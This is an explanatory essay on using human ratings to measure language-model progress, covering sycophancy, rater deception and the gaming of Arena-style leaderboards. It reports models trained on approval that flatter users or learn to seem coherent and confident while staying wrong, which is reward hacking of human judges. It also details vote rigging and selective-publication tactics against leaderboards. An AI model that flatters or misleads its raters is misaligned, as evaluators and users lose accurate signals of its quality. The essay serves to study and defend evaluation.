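According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in routine tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable results.

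User approval therefore failed both as a training signal and as a check on the finished model. The failures were related, since people who enjoy flattery enough to reward it in training will probably also enjoy it in a trial. Coherence ratings would not have helped much, because flattery can be coherent.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow instructions and have no personal stake in the answer. By this reasoning, a panel's coherence ratings should be safer to train on than users' thumbs-up clicks, though the panel may share the weaknesses that Hosking and colleagues found.

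### Is coherence harder to fake?

A defender of coherence ratings could reply that these examples concern general approval rather than coherence. A model can seem friendly or knowledgeable without being so, but a text that seems coherent usually is. Raters need only the text to judge its coherence, so the easiest way for a model to get high ratings might be to write coherent text.

An experiment by Hosking and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Assertive language hid factual errors but had no significant effect on how often people marked a text as contradicting itself. The argument is most convincing for short texts on familiar subjects. If Mara is at home in one sentence and behind the bakery counter in the next, a confident tone doesn't remove the contradiction, and an attentive reader can find it by checking the text.

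Even there, overall impressions can affect the judgement. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with an answer to a different request. People correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also more often as self-contradictory, although whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. If a bad impression makes people see contradictions that aren't there, a good impression may make them overlook real ones. In longer texts, readers also have to remember what came before, so a model could improve its rating by moving contradictory statements further apart without removing any.

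The reply also fails when coherence is real but the content is wrong or empty. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate summaries for coherence on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant that the summary was perfectly clear when read by itself. One post came from a woman who forgot to give her boss the schedule from her other job, and so got no shifts that week. Three of the summaries received these ratings:

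| Summary | Coherence | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| The bare title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" | 7 | 2 |
| A model's summary, wrongly claiming that she had been scheduled for the wrong week | 7 | 3 |
| Another model's summary, with the facts right | 6 | 5 |

These are ratings of a single post, but all the models in the study scored highly for coherence. A model trained to maximise this rating could do so by repeating titles. Sensibleness ratings have the same weakness, since Google's GenericBot scored well on them by replying "I don't know" and "ok".

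Wen and colleagues' question-answering model is a harder case for the defender. After training, it stopped switching sides halfway through an argument, so its writing really was more coherent and deserved a higher coherence score, but it answered no more questions correctly. A coherence rating can therefore be accurate and still mislead anyone who uses it to track capability. Incoherence had been a useful sign that the model didn't know the answer, but the training made its writing coherent even when it didn't know.

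On specialist subjects, raters may even mistake incoherent text for coherent text. Most raters don't know the mathematics needed to judge whether two steps of a proof fit together. An expert may see that the fourth line contradicts the second, while a layperson sees two similar-looking formulas joined by "therefore". As models take on harder work, fewer raters can spot such contradictions, so coherence becomes easier to fake on the tasks where progress would be most interesting to measure.

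### What developers and evaluators can do

Better instructions and training for raters help. In earlier work, a model had learned to write summaries that its raters liked but the researchers considered fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Taking the majority view of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%.

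One of their techniques is especially suitable for judging coherence. Raters wrote down what they thought the summary meant before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they had read the post and knew what the summary was supposed to say.

Raters also need enough time. The stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read, but the judges had three minutes. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. Wen and colleagues' judges already earned a bonus for correct verdicts, so incentives aren't enough if raters can't check the answer in time. Subject experts can check more but are more expensive, and they will also face arguments beyond their knowledge.

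Collecting fresh comparisons during training reduces over-optimisation, because the reward model can learn from the new kinds of text the language model has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the gold score by βd ln k, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round. But fresh comparisons correct only the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer. If people like unwarranted confidence, the reward model will learn that preference more accurately with each round.

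Anyone using ratings to measure progress should therefore keep them out of training. That rules out training on the panel's scores or using them to choose which version of a model to release, which is a mild form of best-of-n selection. Hiring a separate panel for the evaluation is not enough, because different people share many of the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' models misled judges who had not supplied any of the training data.

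A safer evaluation would pair the ratings with a measure that the training did not target. For example, raters could judge the coherence of a model's answers while specialists with no time limit check a random sample for errors. If coherence ratings rise from one model to the next but the error rate stays the same, the newer model may only be better at presenting its mistakes.

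## Gaming public preference leaderboards

Public leaderboards do not keep their ratings out of training. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, so developers have reason to aim for one. With millions of votes, Arena is probably the largest test so far of whether developers can game human judgement.

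The votes measure preference, and coherence is only one reason to prefer an answer. Gaming the leaderboard therefore doesn't necessarily mislead voters about a model's coherence, although several of the methods would work on any public rating.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Near the end of a project, a developer often has several versions of a model that are about equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues, reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies enter many versions under code names, see the results privately, and publish a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

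Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

When several versions of a model are tested, publishing only the best score inflates the published score on average, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose luck is equally likely to add 10 points to a version's score or subtract 10. A single version gains nothing on average. With two versions, the better score is 10 points too high in three of the four equally likely cases and 10 points too low in the fourth, so the average gain is (3 × 10 − 10)/4 = 5 points. With five versions, the average gain is 9.4 points.

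Real errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the expected gain is the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions. The factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. In even matches, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

| Equally good versions | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
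|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since more versions should bring a larger gain. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table, which also falls to about 11 if over a third of the votes have no winner and count as half a win for each model, as in the site's early data. Arena's estimate of the part of the gain due to luck therefore looks about right.

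In practice, the versions aren't equally good. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 11. The highest-scoring of ten versions will then be about 35 points above the average. About 8 of these points are due to luck and will disappear as new votes arrive. The other 27 will remain, because later voters will also prefer that version.

Arena sees this lasting gain as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But a developer who chooses by votes will get the version that best suits voters' tastes, which may or may not be the most capable one. This is best-of-n selection with the public as the reward model. A competitor whose models are just as good overall, but who enters a single version of average quality, will score 35 points lower.

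The team also tried private testing on the live site. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't differ meaningfully. This is statistically correct, since two identical models with such wide intervals would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can pick the higher-scoring copy would still move up four places until more votes came in.

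### What Arena changed

Arena first responded to the study by stressing that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the unpublished scores. He argued that Arena encourages companies to game the ranking if it lets them test dozens of models and hide all but the best. The public also loses useful information about the quality of a company's other attempts.

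The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was an "unstated policy". Arena points out that its rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024. In the passage on such models published that month, LMSYS (2024) wrote that a company would receive its result privately and that the site would then remove the model. The passage doesn't mention testing several versions at once, but a later version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows every developer to do so. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but a small lab could easily have missed that it could enter ten models instead of one. Arena also denied favouring large companies, and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI.

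The study made five recommendations, which Arena has adopted only in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer receives private results |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as the site has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
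| Favour the pairs of models whose ranking is most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new or leading ones |
| List all retired models | The site keeps a public list |

The most useful change may be the preliminary label on the scores of privately tested models. In its reply, Arena had planned to use such a label only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. If 2,000 old votes are still counted alongside 2,000 new ones, half of the gain from luck remains. That gain disappears completely only if the site discards the old votes or new ones greatly outnumber them. Fresh votes will not remove the advantage of having chosen the version that voters like best.

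### Who gets the voters' questions

Developers also learn from each battle what people ask. Those who run their models on their own servers receive every prompt the site sends to those models. Others often have to rely on public data or ask for a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. At the peak, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

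Arena disputed the study's count of open models. It put their share at 40.9% and criticised a figure of 8.8% for leaving out well-known models such as Llama. Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. The study's 8.9% covers 41 models that meet a stricter definition of open source, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable way to run a free chatbot site, but it gives the leading companies more data for fitting their models to the tastes of Arena's users.

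To find out how much such data might help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on the general exam MMLU |
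|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, equivalent to about 205 points on the leaderboard's scale, while the exam score hardly changed. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed test and an automated judge, with no human votes. The team replied that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. But that figure comes from models in general, and the rankings might not agree for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that the data help a model with the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, but weak evidence of how many places the model would gain among human voters.

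Arena users often repeat questions, although one supposed advantage of human ratings is that people can think of new ones. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received, about 20% on average were exact or near repeats of others from the same month. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Even without an answer key to memorise, a developer can train a model on the common questions and find out what kind of answer wins.

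### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Its announcement, which Willison quoted, gave a leaderboard score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the released version ranked 32nd once the leaderboard site had tested it.

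LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies.

Style control, the site's correction for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place. Most of the gap between the two versions must therefore come from something the correction doesn't measure. This may be the friendlier tone, though the versions may also have differed in other ways. Luck probably played a small part, since even the best of 27 equally good versions would gain only about 22 points by chance after 1,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the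 scores of Meta's private versions, so it is unclear how much Meta gained by selecting among them.

The low rank also calls for some caution. The Decoder noted that score differences between many models were marginal, and that the leaderboard placed an older Qwen model above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists contain different models, so their ranks aren't directly comparable. Still, the released Maverick seems to have been a decent model whose chat responses were less appealing than the other version's.

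Maverick's most obvious weakness, keeping track of a long story, would hardly show when a visitor asks for a joke or a short email. The website Fiction.live tests models with questions about long, many-layered stories, such as which characters know what at a given point. With texts of 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%. This ability is close to what a coherence measure ought to capture.

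Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven results on technical problems at the services running the new models, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. His denial doesn't rule out optimising for votes, because Meta could have done that without a test set by learning what voters like.

Arena's current policy prevents a repeat of the Maverick mismatch, in which the tested model differed from the released one. A company that first offers a new model publicly on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. But a company may still optimise a model for human preference if everyone can use it, so models across the industry could become more charming without becoming more capable.

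### Dishonest votes

A developer or fan can also try to raise a model's rank by voting dishonestly. In *Improving your model ranking on Chatbot Arena by vote rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could change the top ranks. In *Exploring and mitigating adversarial manipulation of voting-based leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues, including Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, estimated from an offline simulation that it would take roughly a thousand votes.

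A few hundred votes can matter even on such a large site, because a model's score depends heavily on its own battles. Suppose a new model has won half of its first 1,000 votes. A hundred dishonest votes in its favour would bring it to 600 wins out of 1,100, or 54.5%, and raise its score by about 32 points. For an established model with 50,000 votes, the same hundred would add less than one point. New models, which people most want to know about, are therefore the easiest to promote.

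The arithmetic understates the difficulty of such an attack, because voters see the models' names only after voting and can't choose which models appear. If about 300 models are equally likely to appear, a given model takes part in only one battle in 150, so a dishonest voter would need about 15,000 battles to meet it a hundred times. Min and colleagues' attack needs fewer battles because it also uses votes between other models. A model's score depends on the strength of its opponents, so a vote between two of its rivals can change its rank.

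Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this kind of voting and two other methods on about 100,000 public Arena votes for 55 models. They argue that the Bradley–Terry formula inherits the weaknesses of the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below them.

Suppose three of five voters prefer B to A, so B wins by 3 points to 2. Then a third candidate, C, enters. B's three supporters rank C last, but A's two supporters rank C second, above B. B now gets two points from each of its supporters, for a total of 6. A gets two points from each of its own supporters and one from each of B's, for a total of 7, so A wins even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Some elections in the Pacific state of Kiribati use this system, called the Borda count, and researchers have documented that parties there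 nominate extra candidates for this reason.

A developer could enter extra models on a leaderboard for the same purpose. Fleisig and colleagues also considered people who vote honestly but only ask questions that suit their favourite model, such as questions in a language it handles unusually well.

| Method | Largest rise in rank | Limit in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places | 10,000 votes |
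| Extra models | 15 places | 10 added models |
| One-sided questions | 15 places | 10,000 votes |
| Extra models and one-sided questions | 45 places | Both limits |

These are the largest effects, and 10,000 votes are about a tenth of the dataset. Adding extra models typically raised a favoured model by one to seven places. Fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes were enough to raise a model two or three places, and one-sided questions could change ranks with as few as 500 votes. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were the easiest to promote, because a small rise in score moved them past several others.

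The team didn't try any of this on the live site, for ethical reasons. It found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2,000 votes in the experiment would correspond to about 100,000 there, far more than the few hundred in Min and colleagues' study. Much of the difference may come from which model the attacker wants to promote, because a new model with few votes is easy to move however large the leaderboard is. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for programming and search, have about as many votes as the dataset and are more vulnerable.

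Extra models may already be affecting how other models rank, even when no one is trying to game the leaderboard. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the data, other models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Chance explains some of these shifts but not all. A company with many models on the site might therefore raise or lower the rankings of other companies' models.

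### How few votes decide a rank

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) calculated how strongly each vote affects the ranking, then looked for small sets of changes that would put a different model on top. They considered reversing, adding and deleting votes, and allowed changes to at most 5% of the data. For comparison, they did the same with results from professional basketball.

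| Dataset | Votes or games | Reversals needed for a new leader | Chosen additions needed for a new leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 25 | None found within 5% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 12 | None found within 5% |
| MT-Bench (mostly expert judges) | 3,355 | 46 | None found within 5% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 55 |

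Three votes out of 57,477 were enough to change the leader mainly because the top two models were practically tied. Basketball has the same problem, yet people still consider its results meaningful. An outsider can also only add votes, not reverse other people's, and on three of these five datasets no set of additions within the limit changed the leader. Making the lower-placed of two neighbouring models overtake the other by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. For most of the AI datasets this was still below 1% of the votes, at least when the team could reverse them.

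The calculation also makes manipulation more efficient. In tests, moving a chosen model into or out of the top ranks took about 74 changes on average, compared with 92 using Min and colleagues' method. But a site's operators can use the same calculation to protect a ranking, by checking the most influential votes before they publish it or by collecting more votes where a few would decide the order.

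Deleting a whole model had larger effects than changing single votes. When the team removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena sample, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. This is more drastic than an ordinary retirement, because Arena usually keeps the votes of models it retires. Even so, a model's rank on such a leaderboard depends partly on which competitors the operators include, so it can change from one year to the next without any change in the model.

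### Defences

Arena uses bot detection and hides answers in which a model reveals its name. Fleisig and colleagues could still identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80% precision, and proprietary models with around 40% to 50%, which is well above chance. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified accounts, so that one person can't cast thousands of votes, and checks for voters whose choices always help the same model. They also suggest limiting how many battles a visitor can skip, since skipping makes it easier to wait for a particular model. A large group that mixes dishonest votes with honest ones would still be hard to detect.

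Verified accounts don't help against one-sided questions, because each vote is honest. A leaderboard could sort its prompts into groups, such as languages or subjects, and give each group a fixed weight. Extra questions in one language would then change the score for that language but not its weight in the overall score. Fixed weights would also make scores more comparable over time, because the mix of questions on Arena changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. But somebody has to choose the groups and their weights, and an attacker can look for a speciality that doesn't have its own group.

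Fleisig and colleagues tested a defence against extra models, a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It is based on Nauru's variant of the Borda count, under which nominating extra candidates seems to work much less well than in Kiribati. The formula cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A simpler rule would bar developers from entering many similar models at once, which would also limit selective publication.

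### Arena as a business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company whose customers include the developers it ranks. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and reported more than five million monthly users. It sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with. It launched this service in September 2025, and by December sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million.

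The company has continued to grow. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, citing a TechCrunch report, puts annualised revenue at $100 million in June 2026. Arena has also added a ranking for problems that voters can easily miss, such as taking actions without permission, inventing sources, or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard creates a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that Arena changes scores for paying customers. It publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work, though only the developers see the results of private tests. Adopting the recommendation to make companies publish these results would make the leaderboard more trustworthy, but it might drive customers away, which would have mattered less to a university project.

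### Recruited raters

Some researchers recruit raters instead of relying on whoever visits a website. The PRISM dataset (2024) contains ratings of 21 models by 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to represent the British and American populations. Prolific, a company that finds participants for research, later built a leaderboard called HUMAINE from the judgements of more than 20,000 people in the same two countries. Prolific recruits people across groups such as age and ethnicity and weights the results to match census data. Preferences varied most with age, so a leaderboard with mostly young visitors may misrepresent what the public likes.

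The mix of voters can change which model ranks higher. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers B 60% of the time. If programmers cast 80% of the votes on a website, A wins 56% of them. In a panel where programmers make up 20% of the raters, A wins only 44%. Both results are accurate for the people who voted, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

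A panel's greater advantage for tracking progress is that its organisers can keep its composition the same from year to year. They also know who the raters are, so nobody can vote repeatedly, and they can choose the questions in advance. Most importantly, they can ask raters whether a text is coherent rather than which answer they prefer.

A panel need not be very expensive. If a comparison takes three minutes and raters earn $12 an hour, 1,000 comparisons cost $600 in wages. If the texts are long and each comparison takes fifteen minutes, they cost $3,000. Both sums are small compared with Arena's funding, but a panel that rated hundreds of models on many subjects would need far more than 1,000 comparisons.

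If the public prefers confident and flattering answers, a representative sample will too. Recruiting such a sample also doesn't prevent selective publication, because a developer can hire a similar panel, test 27 versions on it before the official evaluation, and enter only the one the panel liked best.

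## How accurate ratings must be to support a forecast

If a panel rates new models every year, a forecaster can extend the trend in its scores to estimate when models will write as coherently as people. Two kinds of error affect this estimate. Random error comes from chance, such as which texts and raters the researchers picked. It raises some scores and lowers others, and it shrinks as researchers collect more ratings. Systematic error moves the ratings in one direction. If this year's raters are all harsher than last year's, collecting more ratings from them won't remove the error.

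### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer about the same text. But raters who mostly answer yes will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. According to Adiwardana and colleagues, the workers who judged Google's Meena agreed 76% of the time about whether a reply made sense, so they disagreed 24% of the time. With the same mix of answers, they would have disagreed about 41% of the time by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 24/41, or about 0.42.

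Alpha also depends on the texts. Suppose raters call 97% of a very good model's replies sensible and disagree about 5% of them. They would disagree about 5.8% by chance, so alpha is 0.14. Alpha can therefore fall because the models have improved, even if the raters are as careful as before.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. Strict raters, moods and mistakes account for the rest. For yes-or-no answers about many texts, its simplest version is nearly equal to alpha, so either number can stand for the reliability of a single rater, r. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

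R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.2, the average of sixteen raters' scores has a reliability of (16 × 0.2)/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.8, a level researchers often aim for.

Published values for agreement between raters vary a great deal, even for the same texts. Puduppully and Lapata had crowd workers compare summaries of basketball games, and reported an alpha of 0.47 in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021). Two labs later repeated the comparison. *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.13 for coherence, and *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Arvan and Parde, 2023) reported −0.01, slightly less agreement than chance would produce.

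| Ratings | Alpha | Raters per text for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness of Meena's replies | 0.42 | 6 |
| Specificity of Meena's replies | 0.30 | 10 |
| Basketball summaries, original study | 0.47 | 5 |
| Basketball summaries, first repetition, coherence only | 0.13 | 27 |
| Basketball summaries, second repetition | −0.01 | No number is enough |

(The original study and the second repetition give one alpha for coherence, grammar and conciseness together, and nobody recorded how the original team calculated theirs.)

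The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If they all prefer longer texts, the average of sixteen raters' scores will very reliably measure a mix of coherence and length.

### More texts or more raters?

The reliabilities in the table describe how well ratings separate one text from another. A forecaster needs the average for a whole model, which can be accurate even when raters agree poorly about individual texts. If the same k raters each read n texts by a model, the random error in its score has three parts:

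variance of the score = T/n + S/k + E/(nk)

T is the variation in quality between texts, S is the variation in strictness between raters, and E is all other variation, such as that caused by a rater's lapse of attention. If T and S are both 0.2 and E is 0.6, the reliability of a single rater is 0.2.

| Texts | Raters | Ratings | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the gap to human texts |
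|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Rating ten times as many texts hardly makes the raw score more accurate, because the five raters may still happen to be strict. Adding raters helps much more. The last column assumes that the same people also rate an equal number of human texts, and that the researchers track the difference between the two scores. A strict rater then marks down both kinds of text, so the strictness cancels out and adding texts helps more than adding raters.

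A rater's strictness cancels out only if it applies equally to human and machine text. A rater who dislikes machine writing in particular will widen the gap between the two sets of ratings, and rating more texts won't correct that.

If a project can use a new rater for every rating, it is best to spread the ratings over as many texts as possible. With the same variances, 250 texts read once each give a standard error of 0.06, while 50 texts read by five different people each give 0.08. Measuring agreement between raters still requires two readers for some texts.

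### From yearly scores to a date

Suppose a panel has scored the best model in five successive years. Each score has a standard error of 0.2, and the models really improve by 0.5 units a year. The standard error of the slope is the error of one score divided by the square root of the summed squared distances from the middle year:

0.2 / √(2² + 1² + 0² + 1² + 2²) = 0.2 / √10 ≈ 0.06

If human level is 2 units above the line's latest value and the line rises 0.5 units a year, the forecast is 2/0.5 = 4 years. The 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 6.0 years because the forecaster has to extend the line over a period as long as the data cover, so even a seemingly small error in the slope has a large effect on the date.

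Now suppose that raters become harsher towards the models by 0.1 units every year. The measured slope falls to 0.4 and the forecast becomes 5 years. Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings, but it only makes the wrong date look more certain:

| Standard error of each score | Relative number of ratings | Interval without drift | Interval with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.8–6.0 years | 3.3–8.2 years |
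| 0.1 | 4 | 3.3–4.9 years | 4.0–6.3 years |
| 0.05 | 16 | 3.6–4.4 years | 4.5–5.6 years |

With drift, the smallest study's interval is wide enough to include the right answer, 4 years, but the largest study's interval, in the last row, is narrow and excludes it.

By the same arithmetic, this forecast stays within half a year of the truth only if raters become harsher by no more than about 0.06 units a year, a ninth of the models' real yearly gain. The limit is tighter when progress is slower. If models improved by only 0.2 units a year and raters became harsher by 0.1 units a year, the forecast would double from 10 years to 20.

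### Ceilings and bent curves

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Here are three series of yearly gains that all average 0.5:

| Gains between the five scores | Time until human level, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 4 years |
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 2.3 years |
| 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | Never |

If the three series have the same average score, every score in the second and third is within 0.1 units of the straight line. This is half the standard error, so a forecaster would have little chance of telling the three series apart. To detect this much bending reliably, the forecaster would need to reduce each score's standard error to about 0.07, which takes nine times as many ratings. The same problem undermined the 2017 estimate of human perplexity, which depended on how a cubic curve bent beyond its data.

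A ceiling in the scale can produce the third pattern without any slowdown in the models. The ceiling may also be below the threshold. Suppose a forecaster sets human level at 97% sensible replies because raters accepted 97% of what real people said. If a later, slightly stricter panel rejects 5% of flawless replies, even a flawless model would score only 95%, below the threshold.

An S-shaped curve suits scores with a known maximum better than a straight line does. However, early in the series, when scores are still low, many S-curves fit the data equally well but level off in different years.

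### What repeated studies find

Scores from different years can form one series only if later researchers can repeat the original procedure. Often they can't find out what it was. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers on text generation, which contained 478 human evaluations. The papers did not define the quality being rated for 279 of these evaluations, and did not give the question raters answered for 311.

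"Coherence" had eight meanings in these papers, including good ordering, appropriate content, and a combination of fluency and grammar. In one test, nine team members read the same papers and tried to identify which quality each evaluation had measured. Even the five who agreed most reached an alpha, a measure of agreement, of only 0.25.

Many conferences have since introduced checklists, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) points out that authors fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely check them.

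The ReproHum project asks labs to repeat published human evaluations as closely as they can, and the basketball study was one of those evaluations. Workers saw two summaries of the same game and chose the more coherent one. Some summaries were written by people, some by three neural systems (including Macro, the original team's own), and some by a template program that fills the game's statistics into fixed sentences. The table gives the share of comparisons that each won for coherence. The figures for the first two studies are calculated from their published scores.

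| Writer | Original study | Arvan and Parde | Van Miltenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 56% | 50% |
| Macro | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| RBF-2020 | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| ED+CC | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| Template | 24% | 40% | 63% |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that the template, which had ranked last in the original study, ranked first. This may be partly because the instructions asked workers both how coherent a summary was and how natural its ordering of facts was. A worker who concentrated on ordering could reasonably prefer a template that reports the facts in a regular order. Workers also favoured whichever summary appeared first, choosing it 320 times out of 600.

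Arvan and Parde's results correlated with the original at 0.90 across all three qualities, although their raters barely agreed with each other. This can happen because averaging many comparisons can reveal a difference that is almost invisible in any single one. However, the screening may also have contributed to the high correlation. All three studies barred workers who rated a template above a human summary for coherence, which tended to remove people who disagreed with the expected ranking. Arvan and Parde ran their study second and also barred everyone the first lab had excluded.

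A high correlation isn't enough to support a forecast. In the original study, human-written texts won 18 percentage points more of their comparisons than Macro's did. The lead was 3 points in Arvan and Parde's repetition, and there was no lead in the other repetition. A forecaster who didn't know that all three studies used the same texts could have concluded that machines had almost caught up with people.

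*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) collected 26 evaluations that at least one other lab had repeated. It used the coefficient of variation to measure how much the scores for the same system differed between labs. This is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. By the paper's standards, 8 of the 26 evaluations were clearly good (below 10), 13 were medium (around 10 to 30), and 5 were poor. The coefficient for coherence in the basketball study was 21.

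For comparison, *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites typical values below 10% for enzyme tests and 20% to 50% for tests on cells or living organisms. This loose comparison suggests that human ratings aren't unusually unreliable, but one measurement a year with as much variation as a cell test is probably not enough to predict the date of an event four years away.

Studies with more raters and fewer answer options tended to be more reproducible. Comparisons between texts were also more reproducible than direct ratings, with an average coefficient of 16 compared with 23. These patterns come from a small number of very different studies, and the basketball results show that comparisons can fail too. The two worst coefficients, 85 and 150, came from studies in which raters counted contradicted facts and redundancies. This is a problem for tracking long stories, because counting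 contradictions is the obvious measure once nearly every story contains one.

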